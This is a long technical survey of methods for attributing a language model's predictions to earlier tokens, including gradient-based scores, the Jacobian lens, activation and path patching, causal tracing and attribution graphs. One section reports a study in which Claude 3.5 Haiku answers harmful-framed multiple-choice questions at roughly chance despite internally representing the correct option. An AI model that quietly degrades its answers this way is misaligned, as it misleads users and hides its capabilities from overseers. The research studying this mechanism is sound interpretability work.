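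In one example, Semantic Scope traced the prediction "liberal" to the word "Columbia" and "conservative" to "the South". Fisher Scope suits cases such as translation, where several next words would be acceptable and picking one to explain is arbitrary.

The tests covered six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. One task was LAMBADA, a set of passages whose last word depends on distant context, and the other was German-to-English translation. Liu and colleagues set the vectors of the most influential 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens to zero and combined the resulting drops in the correct token's log-probability into one score. These are the drops for three of the models on LAMBADA, where larger is better:

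| Tokens removed by | Llama-3.2 1B | Qwen2.5 3B | Gemma-3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.10 | 1.39 | 0.64 |
| Gradient times input | 1.28 | 1.39 | 1.56 |
| Semantic Scope | 1.30 | 1.34 | 1.64 |
| Fisher Scope | 1.32 | 1.41 | 1.67 |
| Temperature Scope | 1.32 | 1.55 | 1.66 |

Fisher Scope beat gradient times input in all twelve combinations of model and task, but only by 1% to 7%. Semantic Scope beat gradient times input in six. Temperature Scope had the largest lead, 12% for Qwen2.5 3B on LAMBADA, but did clearly worse than gradient times input for Gemma-3 4B on translation.

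It is somewhat surprising that Fisher and Temperature Scope do well, since the test measures the correct token's probability and neither method uses that token. Liu and colleagues conclude that the tokens that matter for the whole distribution also drive the particular predictions within it. If so, the methods are good at finding important context but less suited to explaining why the model gave one likely token a higher probability than another. The test also has the absent-token problem, because it removes tokens by setting their vectors to zero, and some of the drop in probability may come from the unfamiliar input.

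Like rollout, the influence score omits the size of the input. It is also never negative, so it cannot distinguish a token that supports a word from one that counts against it. Liu and colleagues attribute some high scores for early tokens to attention sinks.

### Adding curvature

HETA, the method that Pramanik and colleagues propose, adds second derivatives. They describe how the gradient itself changes as the input changes, and the full table of them is called the Hessian. The score for token i is

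score(i) = M(i) × (½S(i) + ½K(i))

M(i) is a version of attention rollout that ends at the predicted token and accounts for the length of the value vectors. S(i) adds up the sizes of the second derivatives that involve token i. K(i) measures how far the predicted distribution shifts when token i is masked. The halves are weights the user can change.

For 512 tokens with vectors of 4,096 numbers each, the full Hessian would have more than 4 trillion entries. Pramanik and colleagues therefore estimated S(i) by multiplying the Hessian by random vectors, which does not require writing out the full matrix. For their largest model, they estimated S(i) only in the last six layers.

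Curvature can reveal influence that the gradient misses at the top of a smooth hill, where the slope is zero but the surface bends. The HETA paper argues that curvature remains informative where gradients vanish, but this fails on a plateau. The second derivative at position 1 is also zero in the capped toy model, as it is in the paper's own ReLU example. For softplus, a smooth relative of the ReLU that the paper also discusses, the second derivative shrinks about as fast as the first. In such cases only K(i) can detect the influence. Computing K(i) requires masking each token and running the model again, so HETA can't score every position in one pass, as a gradient method can.

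Pramanik and colleagues reported a large lead for HETA when they compared ten methods on GPT-J (6 billion parameters), Phi-3-Medium (14 billion), Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-3B. One measure, Soft-NC, perturbs tokens according to their scores and records how much the output changes. On texts with distracting sentences inserted between related words, HETA scored 10.3 for GPT-J, against 2.05 for the next best method. For Llama-3.1-70B, the scores were 9.9 and 1.55. The lead was smaller on biographies, at 3.80 to 1.91 for GPT-J. Part of HETA's lead probably comes from its design, because K(i) already measures how masking a token changes the output.

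In the test that pairs a story with a science passage, integrated gradients scored below zero on all four models, from −0.28 to −0.41.

### The Jacobian lens

All these methods begin with an output and look back for its causes. The Jacobian lens begins with a state and estimates which words it tends to make the model produce, either immediately or later. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it in July 2026 at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It uses one matrix per layer:

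J(l) = average of ∂z(t′, final) / ∂z(t, l)

The average runs over many texts, over every source position t in each text, and over every target position t′ from t onward. The calculation has five steps:

1. Run a text of 128 tokens through the model and store the residual stream at every layer and position.
2. Pick one coordinate of the final-layer state, add up its values at all positions, and run a backward pass from the sum. At each source position, this gives the combined effect on that coordinate at the same position and all later ones. The causal mask ensures that earlier positions contribute nothing.
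3. Repeat this for every coordinate, which produces a full matrix for each source position and layer.
4. Average the matrices over source positions, and then over 1,000 texts.
5. To read a state, multiply it by the matrix for its layer, apply the model's own final normalization and output matrix, and rank the words by score.

Step 2 sums the effects, while the formula averages them, but this only changes the overall scale, which the normalization removes. Gurnee and colleagues usually stop at the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes adds noise.

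An older method, the logit lens, applies the output matrix directly to a middle layer's state. This assumes that all layers store information in the same format, which is roughly true near the top of the network but much less true lower down. *J-Space* (2026), an article about the Jacobian lens, compares the two lenses on Gemma-3-4B, an open model with 34 layers. After "the animal that spins webs has", "spiders" is the top word in the Jacobian lens at layers 22 to 24. In the logit lens, "spider" appears only after layer 26.

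### What the average gains and hides

A gradient computed on a single text reflects both what a state generally makes the model say and how the model uses that state in that text. Averaging gradients over unrelated texts keeps the general part. Gurnee and colleagues tested a lens built from these averages on six sets of prompts in which the model must work out a word that is neither in the prompt nor the next token. On a prompt about the color of the fourth planet from the Sun, the lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. It recovered the hidden words better than the logit lens on all six sets. Averaging over 10 texts was enough to outperform the logit lens, and using more texts helped only modestly.

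The directions the lens finds also affect the output. On questions that take two steps of reasoning, removing the lens direction for the intermediate word changed the output distribution about twice as much as removing the corresponding logit-lens direction. Through most of the network, the lens predicted the model's next token less accurately than the logit lens did. Gurnee and colleagues see this as an advantage because they want to find words the model is using but is not about to output.

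The lens averages over all pairs of source and target positions, which hides differences that matter for attribution across positions. A text of 128 tokens has 8,256 such pairs. In layer 2 of the toy model, the output at position 3 responds to the three states below it at rates of 0.05, 0.35 and 0.60. Their average, 0.33, is close to the middle rate but far from the other two. Effects that are positive in some contexts and negative in others can also cancel. If "Mars" ranks high at position 20, this shows that a state like that one tends to make "Mars" more likely at some point from position 20 onward, but not which later token it will affect in this text, or whether it will affect any.

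Gurnee and colleagues tried versions of the lens that count only the effect on the current position, count only the effect on later positions, or hold the attention pattern fixed. The results were fairly similar, so the choice matters little for finding hidden words. But this also means that a readout from the standard lens does not distinguish a word the model is about to write from one it may write much later.

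In one experiment, the researchers added the lens direction for "lightning" to every token of the user's message and told Claude that they might have planted a thought in its activations. Claude did not write "lightning" until its reply reached the point where it had to name the thought. The added vector had a strong effect at one later position and little at the others, a difference that no averaged matrix can represent.

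The effect of a lens direction also varies between prompts. *J-Space* reports that swapping directions such as "France" for "China" changed the answer to match in 76 of 192 trials, and doubling the strength raised this to 101. A readout is therefore a reason to intervene on a particular state, but the intervention is needed to show whether that state matters for that prompt.

The lens may also work less well in small models. *J-Lens*, a blog post about a failed replication on GPT-2, reports that the lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested, whether it was fitted on 30 or 150 texts. That result alone would be consistent with the lens's weakness at predicting the next token in Claude. However, the lens also did worse than the logit lens on a second measure, where the post's author had expected it to do better.

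Readouts from early layers are unreliable even in large models. In Claude, roughly the first third are mostly noise, possibly because errors build up as the backward pass moves toward the earlier layers. *R-lens* tests this by adding the three LRP rules to the backward pass and changing nothing else. In a question about the capital of the country sushi comes from, the revised lens showed "Japan" at layer 2 for the word "sushi", while the original showed it only at layer 14. The readouts did not improve in the smallest models tested and improved most in the largest, which has 284 billion parameters. Since the early layers did contain readable words, at least some of the noise came from the method.

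Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described a further refinement, the J++ lens, in *Circuits Updates* in October. The original lens gives every source position equal weight, although some have very noisy gradients. The J++ lens groups similar states at each layer, computes a separate Jacobian for each group, and combines them with learned weights, which mostly discard the groups that give poor readouts. It also uses the LRP rules and filters out spurious words. In their preliminary tests, it found hidden intermediate words more reliably than either earlier lens. The result is still a single matrix per layer, so two positions with the same state get the same readout, whatever text follows them.

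## Evidence from replacing activations

Activation patching measures the effects that attribution patching only estimates. It needs a separate run for every state tested, but it doesn't assume that the output changes at a constant rate, so it gives the right answer even in the capped toy model. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe a procedure that goes roughly as follows:

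1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect and lead to different answers, such as "The Colosseum is in" (the clean prompt) and "The Louvre is in" (the corrupted prompt). Their tokens should line up position by position.
2. Run the model on one prompt and save its internal states.
3. Run the model on the other prompt, but overwrite the state at one position and layer with the saved one. The layers above then compute from the new state.
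4. Measure how far the output moved, for instance by the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris".
5. Repeat this for every position and layer, and draw the results as a heat map with positions on one axis and layers on the other.

The map shows only where the model handles the difference between the two prompts. Both prompts are English sentences about the location of a landmark, so components that handle only those shared features do not appear.

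In the toy model, let the clean inputs be 4, 1 and 1 and the corrupted inputs 0, 1 and 1. The output falls from 1.5925 to 0.8025, a loss of 0.79. Inserting each corrupted state into the clean run gives this map of losses:

| State replaced at | Input | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Position 2 | 0 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Position 3 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.79 |

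After layer 1, patching position 2 alone accounts for 0.35. Another 0.24 has reached position 3 by attention in layer 1, and the remaining 0.20 is still at position 1 until attention moves it to position 3 in layer 2. A researcher who tested only position 1 after layer 1 would measure 0.20 and might conclude that the first input has little influence, although it causes the entire loss. A weak effect at one site can mean that most of the influence is passing through other sites at that layer.

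### Restoring and corrupting

Heimersheim and Nanda call the two directions of patching denoising and noising. Denoising puts a clean state into the corrupted run and tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the answer. Noising puts a corrupted state into the clean run and tests whether the clean state was necessary to keep the answer.

Restoring and corrupting states give the same numbers in the toy model because it is linear, but they differ if the output is capped at 1. The clean output is then 1 and the corrupted output is still 0.8025. Restoring any one of the three layer 1 states brings the output back to 1, and corrupting any one or two leaves it at 1, so each state is sufficient but none is necessary. If the model instead has no cap and writes a certain word only when the output exceeds 1.5, corrupting any one state prevents the word, and restoring only one or two does not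 bring it back. Each state is then necessary but none is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda compare cases like the first to OR gates and cases like the second to AND gates. Corrupting single states therefore shows no effect in the capped model, and restoring single states shows no effect on the word in the model with the threshold.

Even a clear result supports only a fairly narrow conclusion. Restoring the top-layer state at the last position always restores the answer, because the model computes the answer from that state, but this does not show where the answer came from. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that people often call a set of components the mechanism for a behavior after showing only that changing them changes the output. Changing other components might have the same effect, and the behavior might not fail without the ones tested. Testing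 both whether restoring a state recovers the answer and whether corrupting it removes the answer gives stronger evidence, but the corruption test shows only that the state is necessary while everything else stays clean.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, worked out how the two measurements are related:

effect of corrupting = effect of restoring + interaction

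The interaction is the part of a state's effect that depends on whether the rest of the model is clean or corrupted. In the capped toy model, it is −0.1975 for each layer 1 state, which exactly cancels the restoring effect of 0.1975.

They measured interactions in GPT-2 on sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and end with "John gave a drink to", which the model completes with "Mary". An earlier study led by Kevin Wang had mapped the attention heads that GPT-2 small uses for this task, including "name movers" that copy the right name to the end. For one name mover, restoring its output raised the logit of the right name relative to the wrong one by 2.58, while corrupting it lowered it by only 0.29. Corrupting also made four backup heads look unimportant, moving them from between 4th and 12th place to between 15th and 128th. Restoring, by contrast, missed almost all of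 the heads that help detect the repeated name, because they contribute only when other parts of the model are also in their clean state.

The two directions rank heads almost identically when the prompts are very similar. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation was 0.996 on a task where the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. It was 0.15 in GPT-2 medium on the names task when all the names were changed.

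### Following a single route

Replacing a state affects everything that depends on it. In the toy model, replacing the first input costs 0.79, but that number does not show how the loss divides among the three routes to position 3. Path patching measures one route at a time. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, used a two-stage version to test whether particular heads carry information from one position to another:

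1. Run the clean prompt with the corrupted state at the earlier position, and save what the chosen heads output at the later position.
2. Run the clean prompt again with nothing changed except those heads' outputs at the later position, which are set to the saved values.

If inserting saved attention head outputs into a clean run changes the result, that change must have started at the earlier position and passed through those heads. In the toy model, inserting layer 1's saved attention output at position 2 isolates the route through that position, which carries 0.35. Ma and Rui used this method to trace rhyme information through five heads of one Gemma model.

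Path patching can also distinguish two arrangements that look the same under ordinary patching. In the first, component A affects the output only through component B. In the second, A affects the output directly, and B reads from A and strengthens or weakens the signal.

Attention knockout blocks a route and does not need a second prompt. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, set the attention score between a later position r and an earlier position c to minus infinity:

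M(r, c) = −∞ for every head in the chosen layers

Attention from one position to another can be blocked in the same way that the causal mask blocks attention to future positions. Because the weights must still sum to 1, the softmax redistributes the blocked position's share among the others. In the toy model, blocking position 3 from attending to position 1 in layer 2 lowers the output by 0.12, because positions 2 and 3 receive the freed weight.

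A large drop after a knockout shows that the direct route mattered in those layers, but a small drop does not show that the earlier position was unimportant, because its information may already have moved to other positions. For example, if position 3 cannot attend to position 1 in either layer of the toy model, the first input still reaches position 3 through position 2. Researchers have also applied knockouts to whole sentences in reasoning traces.

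### Steering at one position

Patching copies a state from one particular prompt, including whatever else is specific to that prompt. Steering uses an average. To push a model from rhyme sound s toward rhyme sound t, Ma and Rui computed

v(l, i) = average state for t − average state for s

at layer l and position i, and then added αv(l, i) to the state there while the model generated a new line. They measured how often the line ended in the new rhyme. Averaging removes most of what is peculiar to individual prompts and keeps what consistently differs between the two groups.

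Computing the averages takes more data than patching. Ma and Rui used 1,000 prompts to compute the vectors, while their main patching experiments used five pairs of prompts with 20 sampled continuations each. The experimenter must also choose the strength α. Ma and Rui set it to 1.5, which moves the state by 1.5 times the average difference between the groups.

Successful steering shows that a state can change the output, but not that the model relies on it. Steering experiments also need a control, because any large disturbance might change the output. As controls for their patching experiments, Ma and Rui replaced the state with zeros or with a state from an unrelated sentence about the weather. Neither replacement produced the target rhyme more than occasionally, so the effect depended on what the inserted state contained.

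### How a fact reaches the end of the prompt

Causal tracing was an influential early use of restoring. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, completes 1,000 factual statements such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the answer is "Seattle". Instead of using a second prompt, they added random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, here "The Space Needle", which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored one state at a time.

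The heat map showed strong effects in two regions. One was at the last position of the prompt in the top layers, as expected, because the model produces its answer there. The other was at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, where restoring a single state in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of the 18.6 points. Restoring only the feed-forward output at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention output. Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle feed-forward layers recall facts about the subject there, and that attention in higher layers copies those facts to the end of the prompt.

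Geva and colleagues tested the copying step with attention knockout on GPT-2 XL and the larger GPT-J. They stopped the last position from attending to the subject in a window of nine layers for GPT-2 XL and five for GPT-J. In the middle to upper layers, this cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt cut it by 35% to 45%, with the strongest effect in lower layers. The last position therefore seems to collect the relation, such as "is in downtown", before it collects information about the subject. By the time the subject's information moves, the state at the subject's last token contains a good deal about the subject. When Geva and colleagues projected that state onto the vocabulary for "Iron Man", the highest-scoring words included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark".

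Meng and colleagues also changed facts by editing the weights of one middle feed-forward layer, and took the success of these edits as support for their account. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that causal tracing is a poor guide to where editing works. Tracing results explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in edit success beyond what the choice of layer explained. A successful edit therefore does not confirm that the model stores the fact at the traced layer, although the measured effect of restoring that layer's state remains valid.

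The layer that tracing identifies also varies with the prompt's wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) located the Eiffel Tower's link to Paris at layer 16 for "is in the middle of", but at layer 12 or 20 for two other phrasings.

Later studies disagree about which component matters most. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that in Qwen-based models, early attention contributes more than feed-forward layers at the subject's last token. It argues that the earlier method did not suppress attention thoroughly enough to reveal this. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that feed-forward layers dominated at that token in all four models it tested, though early attention made a secondary contribution in Qwen. Two of the four were diffusion models, which don't generate text strictly from left to right. Both studies found that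 the subject's last token matters, so the findings about position have been more consistent than those about layer or component.

### Compensation for damage

Heimersheim and Nanda estimate that the self-repair McGrath and colleagues found offsets about 70% of the original loss. If a component normally adds 1 to the right answer's logit, removing it may lower the logit by only 0.3. A drop of that size is usually still noticeable, but it can make the component rank far too low.

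One remedy is restoring, which measures a component's effect while the rest of the model is still corrupted. Another is to corrupt a suspected group of components together. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues knocked out the name movers, the measured effect of one backup head rose from 0.05 to 0.31, as expected if it partly compensated for them. But three of the four backup heads that behave most like name movers had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were knocked out. Their low scores under corrupting must have some other cause, so a low score alone does not show that one component compensates for another.

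Corrupting a larger group of heads can have a smaller effect. Corrupting the 26 heads in the published circuit for the names task lowered the correct name's advantage by 4.75, while corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit favor the correct name when the circuit is working but push toward the wrong name when it is corrupted. Testing every combination of heads would find such effects, but there are 10,296 pairs to test, even before counting larger groups.

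Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, tested whether a name mover head's measured effect still holds after a change to an earlier head that influences it. This test needs two extra measurements for each pair of heads, one with both heads' outputs replaced and one with the earlier head's output replaced while the name mover is held at its clean output. Patching one head at a time generally provides neither, because the name mover recomputes its output whenever the earlier head changes.

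In the median run, the name mover's effect changed by 2.62% of its typical size, although the largest change within a run was typically 17.4%. The changes were also small in a repeat on 24 new prompts. This does not conflict with the large interactions that Vaidyanathan and colleagues found, because that study compared each head with everything that bypasses it. Kadu and colleagues fixed the outputs of two heads and found that the heads' contributions were nearly additive, but did not test how the earlier head changes the name mover's output.

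### Unnatural states and dormant pathways

A state copied whole from another run is one the model can produce, but it sits among states from a different prompt, and there may be no real text that produces that combination. Copying only part of a state can create a vector that is unnatural by itself. Suppose all natural states lie within a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin. Taking the horizontal coordinate from the point (1, 0) and the vertical coordinate from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove that copying parts of states in this way eventually produces a point outside almost any shape, and they measure such departures for several common methods.

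Moving a state away from those that natural inputs produce is often harmless, because later layers may ignore the direction of the change. But Grant and colleagues also built a small network in which such a change is misleading. The network labels an input A if the sum of three units is positive, and B otherwise. Adding the average difference between the two classes to a B state changes the label to A, as expected. For one kind of B state, however, the positive sum comes entirely from a unit that is inactive on every natural input, so the label changes through a mechanism that the network never otherwise uses.

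The dormant pathways that Makelov and colleagues described work in a similar way. Suppose a state has a disconnected coordinate, which is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and a dormant coordinate, which is 0 in both. Copying the whole corrupted state into the clean run does not change the output. Copying only its component along the diagonal lowers both coordinates by 0.5, which moves the dormant coordinate to a value it does not normally take and changes the output.

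Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, studied how patching activations can work through pathways that a model does not normally use. They planted such pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt when nothing was patched, so they did not change the models' normal behavior. Switching them off showed which interventions depended on them. The risk of such dependence was greatest when an algorithm searched for the most effective direction to patch. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", for the three kinds of pathway that push individual units outside their usual ranges, 81% to 100% of the successful interventions along such directions worked mainly through the planted pathways.

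The distance of a patched state from natural states did not help identify these cases. On the pronoun task, interventions that worked through planted pathways tended to be closer to natural states than the genuine successes were. Penalizing unusual activity in later layers during the search worked better. In GPT-2, it cut the share of successes that relied on the planted pathways from nearly all to under 5%.

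Liu and Chen then looked for the same problem in unmodified models by forcing later units back into their normal ranges and checking how much of the effect disappeared. No successful patch of a whole state depended mainly on out-of-range activity. The main exception was a search in Qwen2.5-7B that had to avoid the direction already known to work. On one grammar task, 49 of that search's 154 successes depended on such activity. The check can miss pathways that combine individually normal values in an unusual way. It caught at most 2.6% of the successes that used planted pathways of that kind, compared with 80% to 94% for the others. On this evidence, patching a whole state is considerably safer than patching a direction found by search, but Liu and Chen could not rule out every hidden pathway.

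### The choice of prompts and measure

Different corrupted prompts reveal different parts of the same computation. For "The Colosseum is in", patching in activations from a sentence about the Louvre locates where the model handles the landmark, while patching in activations from an Italian translation locates where it handles the language. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest making small changes to the prompt when exploring and a wide range of changes when confirming a finished explanation.

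*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) compared five ways of corrupting the instructions given to two robot-control models. Both models reacted strongly when the instruction was empty or had its directions reversed, for example from "left" to "right". They reacted much less when it named an object that was not in the scene. An experiment that only tested instructions naming missing objects would have suggested that the instructions hardly mattered.

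The output measure can change the result too. Adding 2 to a word's logit may raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. A measure based on the word's rank stays the same until the word overtakes another. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers, which changes more steadily. But this difference can rise when a patch lowers the wrong answer's logit without raising the right one's, so they recommend checking each logit separately.

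When the word of interest comes many tokens later, researchers often let the model generate text after the patch and count how many continuations have the expected property. Ma and Rui counted rhymes this way. This count includes the patch's influence through the generated text as well as through internal states. It can also stay at zero if the patch raises the target word's probability too little for the word to appear in a small sample.

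## Evidence from attribution graphs

Activation patching can show that the state at one position affects a later word. But a state holds many kinds of information, so replacing all of it does not show which kind mattered. An attribution graph divides the states into features, which are directions that each tend to represent one concept. It then calculates how much each feature contributed to later features and to the output on a single prompt.

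### Replacing the feed-forward layers

Neurons in a feed-forward layer are hard to use for attribution. Many respond to several unrelated things, and each applies a nonlinear function, so there is no single correct way to divide credit for its output among its inputs. A transcoder is a separate network trained to imitate the layer using many more units, called features, only a few of which are active on any token. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) used transcoders to trace how features affect one another.

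Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the method with a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream x at one layer and helps to imitate the output of that layer and all later ones:

a(l) = JumpReLU(W_enc(l) x(l))

ŷ(l) = Σ W_dec(k→l) a(k), summed over all layers k up to l

Here a(l) contains the feature activations at layer l, and ŷ(l) approximates the output of the feed-forward layer. JumpReLU returns zero below a threshold and leaves larger values unchanged. The training loss penalizes approximation error and active features.

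The transcoder is a far from perfect imitation of the feed-forward layers. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Claude model from 2024, the largest transcoder had 30 million features, about 235 of them active per token, and a normalized reconstruction error of 21.7%. In an 18-layer research model, replacing every feed-forward layer with the transcoder changed the most likely next token in half of the test cases, which excluded easy tokens.

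Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. They add back the difference between the true and imitated outputs as a constant at every layer and position, and they freeze the attention weights and normalization divisors at their values on that prompt. The local model then exactly matches the original's output, but only on that prompt and only as long as nobody changes anything inside it.

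### How an edge crosses positions

After this freezing, the thresholds are the only nonlinearities left. The input to a feature, before its threshold, is a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes, and each contribution is an edge of the graph:

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of the source feature and w(s→t) is the amount that one unit of it adds to the input of the target feature.

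The weight w adds up all the routes from one feature to the other, which run through attention heads if the features are at different positions:

w(s→t) = Σₚ e(t) · πₚ d(s)

The source feature writes the vector d(s), the target feature reads with the vector e(t), and πₚ is the product of the steps along route p. A step up the residual stream leaves the vector as it is. A step through a head from position i to position j multiplies it by α(i→j) × OV, where α is the frozen attention weight and OV is the head's value matrix followed by its output matrix. (With a cross-layer transcoder, the sum also runs over the layers to which the source feature writes.)

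Suppose a feature for the word "Digital" has an activation of 3, and a head at a later position puts an attention weight of 0.4 on that word. If one unit of the feature adds 0.5 to the target feature's input after passing through the head's value and output matrices, the edge weight is 3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6. Effects that pass through a third feature appear in the graph as a chain of two edges, so they do not count toward this edge.

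Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". In the graph, paths run from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features at the end of the prompt that promote words with the right letter in the right place, and then to features that promote "DAG".

### Errors, pruning and grouping

The constants that correct the transcoder appear in the graph as error nodes. They have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced backward ends when it reaches one. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled letters, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, and Ameisen and colleagues could not trace the refusal to its source.

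Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge, scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1, and add up paths of every length:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where A is now the table of scaled edges. This resembles attention rollout, but the paths connect features instead of whole positions. Keeping the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output reduces their number roughly tenfold. For one acronym prompt, 55 nodes remained. Because the calculation ignores signs, it can rank two strong paths highly even if they cancel each other.

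Several of the remaining features often have the same role, such as three that respond to "digital" in different contexts. Researchers group them by hand into supernodes, which involves judgment. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed twelve prompts with "during", but no single feature was active on all of them, so a "say during" supernode would have different members on different prompts. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model group the features based on their descriptions. For 97 of 100 questions about capitals that required an intermediate step, it produced a supernode for that step.

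Graphs also leave out inactive features, although a feature's inactivity can affect the output. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that represent being unable to answer, and familiar names switch them off. A graph of its answer about Michael Jordan would omit those features unless a researcher knew to add them.

### Why the model looked there

The biggest gap for attribution across positions comes from freezing attention. The graph shows what the heads carried from one position to another, but not why they attended there, so an earlier word can be decisive for the output and still have no important edge. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and the graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the output. It does not show that the model attended to "Sally" because that word had followed "Aunt" before. In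 the acronym graph, "National" has almost no influence, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by directing attention.

Kamath and colleagues address this by splitting the attention score between two positions. If the states at the two positions are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ (vᵢᵀ W_QK vⱼ) + terms for biases and errors

where i runs over features at the position that attends, j runs over features at the position it attends to, v is a feature's vector, and W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices. With 100 active features on each side, there are 10,000 pairs to rank.

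In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, this revealed two steps. At the first "Sally", features for first names matched features for titles on the word "Aunt", so heads copied the information that the preceding word was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", heads attended back to "Sally", partly because features at "Sally" marked it as the name of an aunt or uncle. Kamath and colleagues suppressed those features only where they entered the keys of the relevant heads, which were about 3% to 10% of all heads. Claude then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

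They also wanted to know which attention heads carried each edge. A transcoder edge can span many layers and an enormous number of chains of heads, so they instead used sparse autoencoders, which split the residual stream itself into features at every layer. Each edge then spans one layer, and its attention part divides exactly among that layer's heads. However, effects through the feed-forward layers are no longer linear, so those edges may apply only very close to the original run.

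Explaining a score does not fully explain an attention weight, because the softmax makes each weight depend on the scores at every position. A head may attend to one word because something lowered the scores of all the others, and finding such cases still takes manual work. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) look for a few interpretable dimensions along which queries and keys match, rather than a long list of pairs. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes training a model further so that its heads attend to fewer positions. In GPT-2, 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads then accounted for 90% of the attribution. However, those simpler circuits are in the retrained model, and the original may work differently.

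### Wrong answers under a harmful framing

Kamath and colleagues found heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku that, on ordinary multiple-choice questions, attend to the right option because "correct answer" features are active there. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings*, studied what happens to these heads when the user announces a harmful purpose. They wrote 129 two-option questions. Claude answered all of them correctly without the harmful statement, but only 48.1% with it, about what guessing would give. A model that reliably chose the wrong option would score close to zero.

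The "correct answer" features were still more active on the right option in about 93% of cases, so the information was present. But the heads often attended more to the wrong option, which means the error began in the attention layers rather than in a later step that reversed the answer.

Goel and colleagues traced it to a pair of features. The query-side feature is normally active when Claude declines a harmful request and offers an alternative, and the key-side feature marks harmful phrases. Together they lowered the attention score, and their interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs. Suppressing the query-side feature raised accuracy to 93%, and suppressing it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads worked equally well. A graph with frozen attention could not have explained this, because the feature changed the heads' attention patterns.

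Changing the key side gave less clear results. Suppressing the harm feature on the right option did not consistently restore the right answer, but strengthening it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. Goel and colleagues suggest that several features may detect harm together, and they found that error terms also interact with the query-side feature. They present the work as preliminary. Steering can push a suppressed feature below zero, so the recovery to 93% may also overstate the feature's effect at its natural strength.

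### Checking a graph by intervention

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, and the original model may produce the same output differently. Researchers therefore change features in the original model and compare the results with the graph's predictions. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports this test for an unfinished sentence about the capital of whichever state Dallas is in. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly adds "Austin". The graph linked "Dallas" to "Austin" both directly and through "Texas". Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features, as predicted. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from another prompt, Claude answered "Sacramento".

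Part of such a check cannot fail. The usual procedure changes what a feature contributes to the feed-forward outputs over a range of layers, then holds those outputs fixed. Ameisen and colleagues also freeze the attention weights. If feature A has a direct edge to feature B, and B reads the residual stream at the end of that range, the change in B's input is the same sum that was used to calculate the edge. A fall in B when A falls is therefore not evidence for the graph. The test is whether the features after B, and the model's output, change as predicted. Lindsey and colleagues give the most weight to changes in the output, such as the switch to "Sacramento".

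Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time, and compared the effects on later features with the influence calculated from the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, though some of this probably comes from direct effects that had to agree. In a separate test, they made the same small changes to the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had similar directions (a cosine of about 0.8), but they diverged over the following layers, especially in size. Long chains in a graph are therefore less reliable than short ones.

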